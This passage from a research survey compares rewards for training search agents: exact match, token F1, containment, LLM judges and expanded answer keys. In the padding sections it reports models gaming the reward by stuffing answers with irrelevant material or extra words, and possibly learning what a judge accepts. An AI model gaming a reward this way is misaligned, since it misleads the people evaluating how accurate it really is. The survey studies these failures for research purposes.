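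#### What exactly earns the reward?

The Natural Questions training key is narrower than the test key because only one person annotated each training question. If that person marked "to the lungs", a model that answers "lungs" gets no reward. In the worked example, the reward would go to 60 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, but not to 10 other correct answers.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If the gold answers match none of the attempts, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If they match one correct wording but not another, training makes the matching wording more likely.

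A wrong gold answer could do more harm, since the model would be rewarded only for giving that wrong answer. In Google's check, experts judged about one in six single short answers to be wrong. A model that searches might find the correct answer on a page, give it, and get 0. Over many questions, this could train a model to rely less on good evidence, but none of these studies tested for that.

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that could spread such errors further. To avoid paying for searches during training, it replaces the search engine with a language model whose prompt includes the gold answer. If that answer is wrong or outdated, the simulated search engine may write documents that support it. At test time, the trained models use Google, where current pages may contradict the same answer.

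### Does another reward work better?

With token F1 as the reward, a correct answer with an extra word still gets partial credit, but so do some wrong answers, such as "Gospel of Mark" when the gold answer is "Gospel of Luke".

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two rewards in the Search-R1 setup. They also tried a version of token F1 that subtracts 0.1 if the model doesn't search and another 0.1 if it doesn't answer. The table shows exact-match scores.

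| Reward | Natural Questions, 7B model | TriviaQA, 7B model | Natural Questions, 3B model | TriviaQA, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.3% | 64.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% |
| Token F1 | 40.4% | 63.4% | 40.2% | 56.5% |
| Token F1 with penalties | 48.3% | 65.9% | 42.1% | 60.0% |

For the larger model, training on token F1 gave lower scores than training on exact match, even when both versions were scored on token F1 (50.6% against 57.0% on Natural Questions). The version trained on token F1 gave slightly longer answers early in training, averaging 2.85 words or tokens against 2.42. The main problem was that it sometimes stopped answering. Xu and colleagues explain that no answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, so the reward doesn't discourage leaving a question unanswered.

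The penalties fixed this, and partial credit with penalties beat exact match. But the team didn't report results for exact match with the same penalties, so the gain may come from the penalties and not from partial credit.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) found the opposite order in a different setup. It trained a 7B model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then scored it by containment on those two sets and a third. The averages were 39.7% with an exact-match reward, 59.5% with a containment reward and 60.6% with a token-F1 reward. The three models scored similarly on HotpotQA (62.0%, 65.0% and 65.4%), but the exact-match model did badly on the other two sets, scoring only 29.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA against 63.6% for the token-F1 model. The paper attributes this to the strictness of exact match, but such a low score on a training set could also mean that a single run went wrong. Together, the two studies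 don't establish which reward is better.

#### Padding the answer

Models can learn to exploit a reward that tolerates extra words. *R1-Searcher* reports that rewarding any response that contained the gold answer often produced long responses with irrelevant material around it. Sun and colleagues saw models write very long answers to improve their chance of including the right one, and switched to token F1. They call the original reward exact match, but a padded answer would score 0 under that rule, so their scorer probably accepted any answer that contained the gold one. Neither paper gives a rate for this behavior.

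*SanSi* (2026) reports a milder form of padding. Its reward often treated an answer with one added word as equivalent to the shorter one, so training didn't favor the short form. With one version of the reward, the average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words and exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share of answers that a grader marked correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%.

With another version, 17.5% of answers contained the gold answer plus other words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of these, and it classed at most 0.7% of all answers as hedged, so the models weren't listing several guesses. This is the clearest evidence that a reward can change the exact-match score by more than 20 points without changing how often the model is right. Exact match would therefore understate this model's accuracy relative to that of a model trained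 on exact match.

Using different scoring rules for training and testing reduces the problem. *SearchGym* (2026) trains search agents with token F1, as *ReSearch* (2025) did, but uses an LLM judge to score them on Natural Questions.

### Judges and longer keys as rewards

An LLM judge can also supply the reward. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), on models that search with both images and text, reports an average accuracy of 59.5% when GPT-4o gives the reward, 3.8 points higher than with exact match. It used the same GPT-4o prompt for the reward and for the test, so the model may have learned what that judge accepts as well as how to answer correctly. The comparison doesn't include Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

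As in scoring, a judge corrects many errors caused by differences in wording but few caused by mistakes in the gold answers. *EG-GRPO* (2026), which trains search agents, uses a reward prompt that describes the gold answer as "precise and unambiguous" and tells the judge to "focus only on whether the answers match".

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, changed the answer key instead. They took 49,938 training questions, 15,000 of them from Natural Questions, and had five search models answer each one 16 times. A language model removed answers that meant the same as the gold answer. Four other models then checked whether the remaining answers had enough evidence, and a vote decided which to keep. This produced alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions.

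The reward is based on an F1 over whole answers, as in AmbigQA, so it rises when a model gives more of the correct answers and falls when it adds wrong ones. A model that gives one of two correct answers receives partial credit. Under the single-answer reward, it would have received full credit or none, depending on which answer was in the key.

This method finds extra correct answers better than it finds wrong gold answers. It discards all 16 of a model's answers to a question if none agree with the original gold answer, on the assumption that the model can't solve the question. For 13.2% of the questions, none of the five models produced an answer that agreed with the gold answer. Many of these questions are probably difficult, but a question with a badly wrong gold answer would also get no alternative answers.
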